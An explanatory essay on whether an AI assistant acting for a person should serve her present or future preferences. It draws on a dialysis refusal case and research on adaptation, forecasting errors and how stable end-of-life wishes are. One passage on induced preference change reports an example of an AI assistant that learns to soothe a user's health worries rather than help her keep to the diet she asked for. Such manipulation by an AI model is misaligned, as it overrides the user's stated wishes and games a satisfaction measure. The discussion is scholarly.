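# Should an AI serve present preferences or the preferences people will later hold?

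## The question and the terms it uses

Many of people's wishes about their own future change before that future arrives or once it has. Anyone who acts for another person, whether a doctor, a relative or an AI system, may therefore have to choose between what the person wants now and what the person will want later. In medical ethics, the problem arises mainly when patients leave instructions for a time when they can no longer decide. Philosophers have asked more generally whether a preference that someone does not yet have gives anybody a reason to act. AI designers usually represent what a person wants by a single reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and then train a system to score highly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that this rule stays fixed while people's preferences change, so it is unclear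 whether a system should satisfy past, present or future ones.

### The dialysis case

Suppose a woman with failing kidneys tells an AI assistant that she would rather die than live on dialysis, and asks it to draft a refusal of treatment. She understands her diagnosis and can make her own medical decisions. The assistant has evidence that many people in her position later prefer life on dialysis to death.

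In haemodialysis a machine filters the patient's blood, for most patients three times a week for about three hours each time. Patients can read, eat or sleep during a session and can often work and exercise between sessions, but they must keep to a strict diet and drink very little. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), who give this description in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, found no significant difference between the everyday moods of dialysis patients and those of healthy people. Patients who refuse dialysis can instead have conservative kidney management, in which doctors treat the symptoms of kidney failure and try to preserve quality of life. Hole, Rooshenas and colleagues (2025) describe this alternative in *‘It’s basically ‘have that or die’’* and say it is uncertain which of the two treatments does more to lengthen older people's lives or make them feel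 better.

The assistant's evidence needs careful wording. That people on dialysis often rate their lives higher than they expected to is one claim. That people who refuse dialysis usually come to ask for it is another, and the evidence for the former does not establish it. Among the older patients in *Survival of Older Adults Choosing Dialysis or Conservative Kidney Management* (2026), 34 moved from dialysis to conservative care after their initial decision and only three moved the other way. (The counts depend partly on how many chose each path to begin with.)

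Not every refusal of treatment depends on a prediction about daily life. Kimmitt, Snead and colleagues (2025), in *‘That’s why I wanted him to go on dialysis’*, interviewed older kidney patients in England and their families. One man in his early eighties, who was planning for conservative care, said that he had had a good life and did not want "all that garbage" before he died. He may have been wrong about what dialysis is like, but he was also expressing a view about how he wanted his life to end, and a survey of patients' moods could not disprove that view.

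### Preferences, choices, feelings and welfare

A present preference is what a person wants now, including what she now wants for later. The woman's wish not to spend next year on dialysis is a present preference, even though it is about the future. A future preference is what the person will or would want later, which depends on what happens to her. If the woman starts dialysis, she may be glad of it or regret it in a year. If she refuses and dies, she will have no later preferences.

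The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone ranks one thing above another from her own point of view. The woman ranks death above life on dialysis. That ranking is a state of mind, whereas a choice is an action. If she signed a consent form for dialysis believing it was for a transplant, she would have chosen dialysis without preferring it. Some economists have tried to do without the distinction. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices so that economics need not refer to mental states. Critics reply that people have preferences over things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery prize they win, and that most serious choices depend on beliefs about consequences as well as on what a person values.

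Feelings differ from both because they are states a person is in at a particular time, such as contentment or dread, and not rankings of options. A patient may be cheerful on most afternoons and still think, on reflection, that she would rather never have started treatment, while another may dread every session and prefer to carry on.

Welfare is what is good for a person, and philosophers disagree about what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences sets out three views. The material view defines welfare by conditions such as food, shelter and health care. The wish-based view defines it by how far a person gets what she wants, and the third view defines it as a mental state such as happiness. The wish-based view has trouble with misinformed wishes. Its defenders commonly respond by counting only the preferences a person would have after calm deliberation with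 full information, though these are hard to work out. The happiness view gives no grounds for objecting to an arrangement under which people are content despite being poor or oppressed.

Some preferences are not about the person's own welfare. A man in his late sixties told Kimmitt and colleagues that he would not want a treatment that his wife would have to commit to every day and every night. Such preferences are one reason not to equate what a person prefers with what is good for her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), criticises attempts to define welfare by preferences and preferences by choices.

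### Five ways a preference can change

Sometimes a person's preference changes because they learn a new fact about the world. For example, a woman refuses dialysis because she cannot face travelling to a clinic three times a week, then withdraws her refusal when she learns that she could have treatment at home.

Sometimes she corrects a forecast error, a wrong prediction of how she will feel or fare in a future condition. For example, the woman expects dialysis to make her miserable every day, tries it for three months, finds most days bearable and decides to continue.

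Value change is a change in what a person cares about that doesn't come from correcting a factual mistake. The woman used to put her independence above everything. After a year of illness, she cares more about time with her granddaughter, though nothing she believed about dialysis has turned out to be false.

Loss of mental capacity can also change what a person wants. The woman develops dementia, no longer understands what the refusal was for, and clearly seems to enjoy the company at the clinic. Her values may have changed too, but losing capacity is different from changing values, because a patient with failing memory can keep her old convictions and be unable to act on them.

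A further possibility is induced change, in which an adviser's own conduct alters the preference it is supposed to satisfy. This would occur if the assistant showed the woman story after story about contented dialysis patients until she gave up her refusal. Carroll and colleagues give a milder example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Its designers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it has learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and she ends up approving of what it did and truly satisfied with a diet she had asked it to keep her from.

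Human advisers also induce changes in preference. One wife told Kimmitt and colleagues that she spent about a month persuading her husband to accept dialysis, and that he finally agreed because he felt he was not being fair to her. It is hard to tell from her account whether he had come to want dialysis or had only consented to it. Induced change also overlaps with the other categories. An adviser can change someone's mind by telling her a relevant truth, by working on her values or by wearing her down, and people go to teachers and therapists partly to be changed.

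### Why new facts and corrected forecasts are easier

A person who learns that she was wrong about the facts has not abandoned her values. Elementary decision theory makes the point exact. Suppose that she evaluates an option X by averaging over the ways things might turn out if X happens, and gives each outcome a weight equal to its probability:

U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

Here w stands for a complete way things might go, P for how likely she thinks it is, and u for how much she values it. With invented numbers, death has a value of 0, a bearable life on dialysis +5 and a wretched one −10. If she thinks dialysis has an 80% chance of leading to a wretched life and a 20% chance of a bearable one, its expected value is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 5 = −7, and she prefers to die. If she then discovers that the probabilities are the other way round, the expected value is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = +2, and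 she prefers dialysis, even though u has not changed.

Richard Jeffrey used a model of this sort in 1977 to describe how preferences respond to new beliefs. In his model, a person who learns something adopts the ranking she already held for the case in which it was true. An assistant that tells the woman the real odds is therefore helping her apply her own standards.

Value change works differently. Suppose she still thinks a wretched life is four times as likely as a good one, but she now values even the wretched life at +1 because her granddaughter would be in it. The expected value of dialysis is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = +1.8. Her earlier and later selves agree on every probability but disagree about what to do, and no further fact about dialysis will settle the disagreement. Loss of capacity adds a doubt about whether the later wish has the same authority, and induced change adds a doubt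 about where that wish came from.

Beliefs and values are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Three months on dialysis may teach the woman how it feels and also change what she cares about, and a reversed preference looks much the same from outside in either case. A useful test is whether she would have wanted dialysis at the start had she known what she knows now. If so, she has corrected a mistake rather than changed her values. Some economists have doubted that a separate category for changed values is needed. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that even addiction and fashion fit a model in which underlying preferences stay the same and only information, prices and income change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives reasons to think that this goes too far. One is that behaviour shifts with hormones and age. Another is that self-restraint makes little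 sense unless a person's motives can change.

### Adaptation, projection and advance directives

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the emotional effect of a lasting change in circumstances. For example, a dialysis patient may be miserable in the first month of treatment but find it unremarkable by the twelfth. Adaptation is common, but *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) mentions noise as an exception, since people tend to expect that they will get used to it but tend to grow more irritated instead.

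Projection bias is the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. People who have it usually see which way their tastes will move but underestimate how far. Loewenstein and colleagues write the prediction as a mixture:

predicted u(c, s) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

The letter c stands for an experience, s for the state the person will be in when she has it, and s′ for the state she is in today. When α is 0, she predicts correctly, and when it is 1, she assumes that her tastes will not change. The paper's example is dialysis, where c is being a dialysis patient and s is how accustomed the person is to it. Suppose life on dialysis is worth 0.6 to someone used to it and 0.2 to someone who is not, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). With α at one half, a newcomer will predict 0.4, because she foresees some adaptation but too little.

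The same pattern appears in matters that people know well. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who were hungry when they chose and expected to be hungry when the snack arrived, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy one. The figure was 56 per cent among those who were full but expected to be hungry, and 26 per cent among those who were full and expected to be full again.

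An advance directive gives instructions about a person's medical care for a time when she can no longer decide. It may name someone to decide for her, or state what she wants, in which case people often call it a living will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses the term precedent autonomy for cases in which others carry out a patient's earlier decision, made in anticipation of her present circumstances. The document the woman asks for could decline treatment that her doctors are offering today, in which case she can withdraw it tomorrow. It could also cover the years after a stroke or the onset of dementia, and so may take effect when she is no longer able to reconsider.

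### The main candidate answers

One answer is to serve the present wish, so the assistant drafts the refusal because the decision is hers and she has made it. Medical law tends toward the same answer for patients who have lost capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox view is that whoever decides for such a patient should follow her advance directive if there is one. Otherwise, they should work out what she would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment.

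Another answer is to serve the later wish. Under this answer, if the woman would later be glad of a year on dialysis, that later judgment should guide the assistant now. Carroll and colleagues attribute the appeal of this view to the idea that people's wants and evaluations generally become more refined with time.

A third possibility is to weigh both the woman's present preferences and the ones she will hold next year. Someone then has to decide how much each counts. This is like combining the preferences of different people, but harder, because the assistant can influence what she will want next year.

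Or the assistant might aim at the woman's good instead of serving either wish. Medicine's best interests standard is similar. It means deciding by what would be good for the patient, and the orthodox view reserves it for cases where nobody can tell what she would have chosen. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also reject preferences as the target, but they don't replace them with welfare. They argue that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards that belong to the role of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in how such assistants behave should help settle those standards.

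## How well people predict life with illness or disability

Many people with serious disabilities report a good or excellent quality of life, although most outsiders would call such lives undesirable, a mismatch known as the disability paradox. Graham (2021) says in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* that the same disparity between patients' reports and healthy people's estimates appears in cancer, stroke, arthritis, traumatic brain injury, cerebral palsy and muscular dystrophy.

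In one of the early measurements, Sackett and Torrance reported in 1978 that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people estimated it at 0.39. Healthy people may think dialysis is worse than it is, patients may overrate their own lives, or the two groups may mean different things by the same number. If the first explanation is right, the gap suggests that a woman who would rather die than live on dialysis is too pessimistic about her own future. The other two explanations don't support that conclusion.

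### Dialysis patients' moods over a week

Riis and colleagues recorded people's moods as they occurred, which leaves little room for faulty memory or a general wish to sound cheerful. They gave handheld computers to 49 haemodialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. For most participants, the device beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute period of the day. Participants then rated the mood they had been in just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Over the week, patients answered about 39 times each and healthy people about 43 times.

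At the end of the week, the researchers asked everyone to estimate their mood in a typical week. They also asked both groups to imagine being the dialysis patient in a written scenario, and the patients to imagine never having had kidney trouble.

| Average mood, from −2 to +2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Own estimate of a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
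| Estimate for the dialysis scenario | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people therefore expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.05 points, and patients believed that kidney disease was lowering theirs by about 0.55. The measured difference in mood between the two groups was 0.13. The scenario does not seem unfairly grim, since patients' estimates for it almost matched their estimates for their own typical week. Healthy people also predicted a negative average mood, while patients' actual average was positive. Such an error is unusual. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of research on how people predict feelings, people are generally good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad and much worse at predicting how strongly or for how long.

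Dialysis may well lower everyday mood somewhat, even though the difference of 0.13 was not statistically significant. With 49 pairs, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.23 and could easily have missed a smaller one. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about −0.06 to 0.32. Even 0.32, the top of that range, is less than a third of the loss that healthy people predicted.

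Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the average would look too good if the unhappiest ones declined. Riis and colleagues gave a short mood questionnaire to 126 of the 164 patients who had declined, and 79 per cent of them completed it. Those who did averaged 0.74, close to the participants' 0.70. This is reassuring, though one rating of a typical week is a cruder measure than a week of sampling. The check also missed anyone who had refused dialysis, given it up or died soon after starting. Everyone in the study had been on dialysis for at least three months, with an average of 3.3 years, and the average age was 49. The results are therefore a weaker guide to the first weeks of treatment, or to how a person of eighty would find it.

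Walsh and Ayton found a similar pattern in 2009 among people with diabetes, asthma, haemophilia, epilepsy or kidney disease. The Happier Lives Institute reports that these patients rated their happiness at 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. Healthy people rated their own at 6.3, which was not significantly different, but guessed that the patients would say 3.9.

### Permanent and reversible colostomies

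In a colostomy, a surgeon brings part of the large intestine to an opening in the abdomen, where waste collects in a bag. An ileostomy does the same with the small intestine. Surgeons can later reverse some of these operations but not others, and which kind a patient receives depends mostly on anatomy. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues used this to compare people with essentially the same disability but different prospects. They surveyed 71 patients, 30 with a permanent opening and 41 with a reversible one, at one week, one month and six months after they left hospital.

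Patients with permanent openings grew more satisfied with their lives, from an average of 4.06 to 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 7, and from 5.57 to 6.89 on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Patients who could hope for a reversal went from 4.44 to 3.95 on life satisfaction and from 5.80 to 5.29 on the ladder. Neither decline was statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that these patients did not improve. The groups did not differ in how much their symptoms troubled them, and symptoms such as leaking bags bothered both groups more as the months passed, so easier symptoms cannot explain why the patients with permanent openings became happier.

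Smith and colleagues suggest that people may put off the painful process of accepting a loss while they still have an alternative. A patient expecting a reversal may also keep comparing the present with a better future. In both explanations, adaptation depends partly on what a person expects, not only on time. If the finding carries over to dialysis, someone waiting for a transplant may adapt less well than someone who regards dialysis as permanent.

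The evidence is thin, however, because only 33 patients gave usable ratings at six months, 19 in the permanent group and 14 in the temporary group. An analysis limited to those 33 gave much the same result. Cancer was a more common cause in the permanent group and inflammatory bowel disease in the temporary group, a difference the researchers tried to adjust for in their statistical models. They also excluded ratings from patients who had already had their reversal, so the temporary patients left at six months were still waiting for theirs, and disappointment at the wait might have lowered their ratings.

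In recent interviews, patients differ in how fully they feel they have adapted to a stoma. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a 2026 review of qualitative studies, describes people who found the first period hard and then gradually reconnected with life. One patient was taking courses in jewellery, leather bags and painting three days a week. Participants in *Self-management experience in adults with colostomies due to colorectal cancer* (2025) described reaching a routine, but they called the colostomy "endurable" and did not feel used to it.

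### Why healthy people expect worse

One proposed explanation is that people focus on what an illness would change and overlook what would stay the same. Someone imagining dialysis thinks of the machine and the diet, but not of the television programmes and family quarrels that would continue as before. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion. Its best-known demonstration is a 1998 study of where people live rather than illness, in which Schkade and Kahneman found that people in California and the American Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives. Both groups, however, expected Californians to be about 0.6 points happier on an 11-point scale, because they gave too much weight to the weather.

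If focusing also explained the errors about illness, reminding people of the rest of their lives should make their forecasts less gloomy. Riis and colleagues cite work by Ubel and colleagues in 2001 and Baron and colleagues in 2003 as evidence that this account is less plausible for health. The wording of the question may matter too. Feng and Lu (2026), in *Divergent directions of bias*, describe earlier experiments in which people predicted their feelings about a particular event well but their feelings in general poorly. A healthy person may thus be roughly right about how she would feel when thinking about dialysis, but wrong about how often she would think about it.

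A different mistake is neglecting adaptation, as when a person imagines becoming a dialysis patient and assumes that the first shock will last. In the Riis study, researchers told 42 of the 49 healthy participants to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year. Those 42 still predicted an average mood of −0.35, so knowing that time had passed did not lead them to expect recovery.

The patients' own answers are further evidence, because they were about as cheerful as healthy people but thought they would be much happier if they had never been ill. So adapting to illness had not made them aware that they had adapted. They may instead have imagined the joy of being cured, which would also fade. Smith and other colleagues reported something similar in 2006, when former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did.

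A third possibility is that healthy people predict correctly and patients use the scale differently. A man with lung disease might rate his life 70 out of 100 but mean 70 for someone with bad lungs. This is called scale recalibration, and it happens in some surveys. When Ubel and colleagues asked older adults to rate their health in 2005, the ratings were higher if the top of the scale meant perfect health for someone their own age than if it meant perfect health for a 20-year-old. If the question didn't specify a standard, people seemed to compare themselves with others their own age.

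Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008), devised a way to detect recalibration. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate 25 conditions from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (an ideal quality of life). The conditions ranged from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down and included unemployment, insomnia and a bad marriage. If patients merely use higher numbers, giving 70 to a life that a healthy person would score at 55, they should rate every condition higher and rank lung disease in the same place as healthy people do.

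Lung patients ranked lung disease higher than healthy people did, and diabetes patients did the same for diabetes. Neither patient group differed from healthy people in how it rated or ranked the other group's illness, and all three groups gave about the same average score across the whole list. For lung disease, the evidence from rankings is stronger than that from ratings, where the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test. Recalibration of the whole scale therefore cannot explain the gap between patients and healthy people for these two illnesses.

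In the same survey, healthy people rated their own quality of life at 82.7 on average, higher than lung patients (73.0) and people with diabetes (78.5). But healthy people gave the lung disease scenario only 54.4. They imagined a loss of about 28 points, while the actual difference between healthy people and lung patients was about 10.

Ranking cannot show why patients see their own illness more favourably. Lacey and colleagues give the example of a disabled woman who comes to care less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits. They count her as better off, since her higher rating isn't an artefact of the scale. Her rating rose because her values changed, not because she corrected a mistaken forecast. Whether judgements formed this way deserve trust is a question more for philosophy than for survey design.

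In the dialysis study, patients' recollections of their week averaged 0.70, the same as the devices had recorded. They did not exaggerate, as some suspect patients do, perhaps to please the people who care for them. Healthy participants recalled an average of 0.60 but had recorded 0.83. People who underrate their own lives may also underrate other people's, which could explain a small part of the gap.

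Neglect of adaptation has the most support among these explanations, at least for dialysis, though the support is partly indirect. Riis and colleagues showed that a large error remained when memory and exaggeration could not explain it, but they did not test whether getting people to think about adaptation improved their forecasts. They also conceded that patients might have meant something different by "very pleasant". Graham argues that even if some disabled people overrate their lives, it is highly implausible that someone who reports a good quality of life would really be better off dead.

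### When patients expect too much

People who have just become ill or disabled can make the opposite mistake, expecting more improvement than they experience. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2011) surveyed people who had recently lost a limb, on average 45 days after surgery and again about three months later. Among the 32 with complete answers on well-being, the average score was 56.2 in the first survey. They expected it to rise to 63.4, but it was 56.1 in the second. They also expected their general health to improve from 41.4 to 50.0, but it fell to 35.0.

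The paper's colostomy patients did better than the amputees but less well than they had hoped. They expected their well-being to rise by about ten points in the month after the first survey, but it rose by about four. Afterwards, they remembered a rise of about nine. Their physical functioning improved roughly as they had predicted, so a general failure of recovery cannot fully explain why their well-being rose less than expected.

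These patients were probably largely the same people as in *Happily Hopeless*. Both papers start with 107 patients at the University of Michigan Medical Center and exclude 11. Peeters and colleagues used a broader measure of well-being and focused on prediction errors, and they found no significant difference between permanent and temporary patients. Their finding doesn't refute the earlier result, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on it.

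Studies of kidney transplants can test what dialysis patients believe about life without dialysis. The Happier Lives Institute describes a 2008 study by Smith and colleagues in which patients awaiting a transplant expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher a year afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, but reported an improvement of 15. They also remembered their lives before the operation as much worse than they had said at the time. *Preoperative Treatment Expectations and Their Association with Postoperative Quality of Life*, a systematic review from 2026, includes another transplant study, by Schulz and colleagues in 2014. Quality of life rose after the operation but fell short of expectations. The shortfall was moderate for physical quality of life and small for psychological and social quality of life.

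Patients can mispredict life after treatment when they are told too little about it. A recipient writing in *Life After Kidney Transplantation* (2025) had expected life to return to normal, partly because of the impression the transplant team gave and partly because of celebratory stories about donation. The new kidney did restore the writer's health, but nobody had explained how hard the adjustment would be or what long-term suppression of the immune system involves.

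Such findings are compatible with the healthy people's pessimism, because a person can underestimate life with a disability beforehand and still overestimate how much he will improve once he has it. Suppose a man who has never been disabled predicts that his well-being after an amputation would be 30 (an invented figure). Six weeks after the operation it is 56. He notices that the worst is over, expects to keep improving and predicts 63, but he stays at 56. Peeters and colleagues suggest that much of the adaptation may have taken place in the weeks before the first survey.

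Errors of memory matter to anyone who collects patients' stories, because a patient who says she was miserable at first and has improved greatly may be describing what she assumes happened. Her account of how she feels today is better evidence than her estimate of how much she has improved.

### Losses that last

Panel studies interview the same people every year, so they can show what some people were like before and after a disability began, which a matched comparison like the dialysis study cannot. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used a British panel and counted people as disabled if they were too ill or impaired to work. They had at least five consecutive years of answers from 61 of those who became disabled. Life satisfaction in this group, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged about 4.8 in the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two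 years later, a recovery of a little over a third of the loss.

To use the whole panel, the two economists estimated an equation of this form:

LS = α₀ + α₁·D + α₂·P + α₃·(D × P) + controls

LS is life satisfaction in a given year. D is 1 if the person is disabled that year and 0 if not, and P is the share of the previous three years that the person spent disabled. The effect of disability on life satisfaction is α₁ in the first year and α₁ + α₂ + α₃ after three years. If people adapt, the later figure is closer to zero. For moderate disability, the estimated effect shrank by about half, from −0.407 to −0.407 − 0.055 + 0.266 = −0.196. For severe disability, where people could not manage at least one everyday activity such as climbing stairs or dressing, it shrank by about a third, from −0.600 to −0.406.

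The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same data in 2007 and found essentially no adaptation to disability. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, Lucas says that "adaptation is not inevitable", although most people return to their earlier level within a couple of years of marrying. Oswald and Powdthavee think the disagreement over disability comes from statistical method. They used a fixed-effects model, which compares people only with themselves in other years. Lucas used methods closer to a random-effects model, which also draws on differences between people. When Oswald and Powdthavee ran a random-effects model, the adaptation disappeared, and the loss from severe disability went from −0.959 at first to −1.057 after three years.

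One reason to prefer within-person (fixed-effects) estimates is that people who became disabled were already less satisfied than average beforehand, at about 4.8 against 5.28 for people without disabilities. Comparing different people can wrongly attribute some of that earlier shortfall to long disability. But the fixed-effects estimates are not stable either. Among people who answered in every year, estimated adaptation to severe disability was above 60 per cent, and the estimate for moderate disability was consistent with complete recovery in satisfaction. Oswald and Powdthavee say they could not resolve all the differences between their analysis and Lucas's.

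Their main estimates still show a lasting loss, whereas the dialysis study found only a small difference. The groups were different, since the people in the British sample could not work, whereas dialysis patients often can. The measures also differed, because panel members judged their lives, while the dialysis study mostly recorded moods. The dialysis patients did answer a question about life as a whole, and their average of 1.1 was not significantly below the healthy people's 1.3 on a scale from −3 to +3, but with so few participants the study could have missed a modest difference.

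Some conditions seem to allow less adaptation than others. The Happier Lives Institute cites a 2011 study by Carol Graham and colleagues in which people with chronic pain were less satisfied with life than people with severe physical impairments. It also reports that Mukuria and Brazier found in 2013 that depression and anxiety were associated with much lower happiness than extreme pain was. The institute's explanation is that a paralysed person can be absorbed in a conversation and forget about the paralysis, while pain and low mood keep drawing attention. But Greene, Sturm and Evelo found in 2016 that the public expects people to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia.

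This evidence compares the happiness of people with different conditions, so it does not show how anyone adapts over time. Low mood is also part of depression, so depressed people naturally report less happiness. Still, it would be a mistake to tell someone who dreads constant pain that people get used to most things.

### From a group average to one person

Individuals varied widely around these averages. The standard errors in the dialysis study imply that patients' weekly moods had a standard deviation of about 0.5 around their mean of 0.70. If the moods followed a bell curve, about 8 per cent of patients would have had a negative average for the week. The healthy people's forecasts varied even more, and on the same assumption about three in ten of them would have predicted a positive mood on dialysis. In the lung disease survey, a similar calculation suggests that about one patient in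 five was below the 54.4 that healthy people had guessed.

The dialysis study also compared one group's forecasts with another group's moods. It can therefore show that healthy people are too pessimistic on average, but it cannot show whether those who dread dialysis most would cope worst. That requires a forecast and an outcome from the same person. The amputees provided both, and the means, spreads and test statistic that Peeters and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual well-being. Those who expected to do well tended to do better than the rest, even though the group as a whole was too hopeful. Such forecasts are therefore worth considering even when they are wrong on average. But the amputees already knew what their condition was like, and people who have never experienced an illness may forecast less accurately.

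Even the direction of the error can depend on who is forecasting. Feng and Lu asked 34 students and 34 people over 65 to predict their reactions to described scenes, then showed them matching pictures a week later. The students overestimated their positive feelings and the older people underestimated theirs. Looking at pictures is very different from living with kidney failure, so these results can't be used to correct an older patient's forecast, but they suggest that a correction based on one age group may not suit another. The evidence on income is mixed. Lacey and colleagues mention earlier work by members of their team in which people with little money adapted to disability more gradually, but Oswald and Powdthavee found no significant evidence that income changed the effect.

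If the woman considering dialysis resembles the patients in the study, her everyday mood would probably be better than she expects. This inference is weaker if she is much older than they were, has severe pain or has a long history of depression. Mood is also only part of what she may care about. Riis and colleagues note that people value meaning, achievement and identity, which may be quite independent of mood.

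Once someone is living with a condition, their own report is better evidence than any average. Graham describes a patient diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, whom doctors had presumed unaware for 12 years. Researchers asked him to answer yes or no by imagining particular activities, and read his answers from a brain scanner. He told them he was not in pain and enjoyed watching hockey on television. In a survey Graham cites, 82 per cent of healthcare professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state.

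## How much treatment wishes change over the course of an illness

A patient may find illness more bearable than she expected and still refuse the same treatments as before. Researchers measure how often treatment choices change by asking the same people about them more than once, weeks or years apart. If wishes like those of the woman refusing dialysis change often, a refusal she signs today is weak evidence of what she will want in two years.

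In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 studies of changes in patients' goals and preferences, covering 5,711 people with conditions such as advanced cancer, heart failure and kidney failure. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. They conclude that advance care planning, in which patients discuss and record their wishes for future care, should prepare patients and families to make decisions when they are needed instead of relying on what patients wrote down earlier.

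### How the 2025 review counted change

Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed a goal or preference at least once during a study. Where a study gave several figures, they used the highest. Some studies asked about specific treatments such as resuscitation, some about the choice between longer life and comfort, and some about where patients wanted to die. A man who wanted to die at home, then in a hospice, then at home again would count the same as one who changed his mind once and permanently decided against life support. However, a few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which would make change look rarer than it was.

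Changes in patients' wishes were associated with their health, their emotional state and how well they understood their prognosis. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless tended to start valuing quality of life over living longer. Patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to wanting aggressive care in one study and to change where they wanted to die in another. Most of these links were found in only one or two studies each. No study found that age or gender made a difference, and the trials that tested advance care planning did not find that it made wishes more or less stable.

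### Inconsistent answers without a change of mind

People sometimes answer the same question differently even though their view has not changed. They may misread the question, be tired, or find the options almost equally good. A count of everyone who ever changes an answer will include this measurement noise, and will include more of it the more often researchers ask.

Suppose a patient consistently prefers comfort to a longer life, but has a 10 per cent chance of giving the other answer on any one occasion. After two interviews, she appears to have changed if exactly one answer is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. For n interviews and an error rate e, the formula is:

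P(appears to change) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ − eⁿ

If a patient's wish about a treatment never changes, she can still appear to change her mind because of errors in her answers. In a yes-or-no interview repeated six times, with an independent 10 per cent chance of error each time, she appears stable only if all her answers are right or all are wrong. The probability that she appears to have changed her mind is therefore 1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶, or about 47 per cent. A study would be expected to count nearly half of such patients as unstable.

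| Interviews | 5% error rate | 10% error rate | 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 18% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 34% | 48% |
| 6 | 26% | 47% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 52% | 68% |

Patients in the reviewed studies had between two and seven interviews. Across the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, the share of patients who changed their wishes was 7 percentage points higher for each extra interview (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 12). With a 10 per cent error rate, noise alone would produce almost the same average rise per interview between two interviews and seven. The match is partly luck, because real changes also accumulate over more interviews, and 15 studies are too few for a precise estimate.

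The length of follow-up made no detectable difference, which is surprising if wishes drift steadily as an illness progresses. But the confidence interval includes a rise of up to 0.7 points a month, so slow drift remains possible. Murali and colleagues interpret the effect of extra interviews differently. They think wishes change so quickly that infrequent interviews miss many of the changes. They cite a study of terminally ill patients whose will to live, reported every 12 hours, fluctuated with their health and emotions.

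One of the 25 studies gives enough detail to compare with the noise model. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, interviewed 104 American patients whose oncologists expected them to live six months or less. Patients chose between extending life as much as possible, even with more pain, and relieving pain as much as possible, even if it shortened life. A month later, 20 patients (19 per cent) gave the other answer. Over follow-ups of one to three months, 33 patients (32 per cent) switched at least once, and one of them switched at every monthly interview. If every patient had a fixed preference but gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, about 29 would have appeared to switch over the same number of interviews.

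That doesn't show that the changes were noise, since real changes could produce the same total. There is also some evidence that they weren't all noise. Of the patients who did not describe themselves as terminally ill, 14 of 48 switched within a month, compared with 6 of 48 among those who did. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it makes sense, because patients who have not yet taken in their prognosis still have an important fact to learn.

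In *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, Lockhart, Ditto and colleagues asked older people which states of health they would consider worse than death. They found that judgements became less stable as the interval between interviews grew. The states included coma, chronic uncontrolled pain and being unable to communicate or to reason and remember. For each of these, between a quarter and a third of the people who had first called it worse than death later rated it better than death. Noise may account for some of those reversals. But noise alone would cause as much disagreement between interviews a month apart as between interviews two years apart, so it can't explain why reversals became more common with time.

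### Why an earlier review found stability

In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues found that in 17 of the 24 studies for which they could calculate stability, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same.

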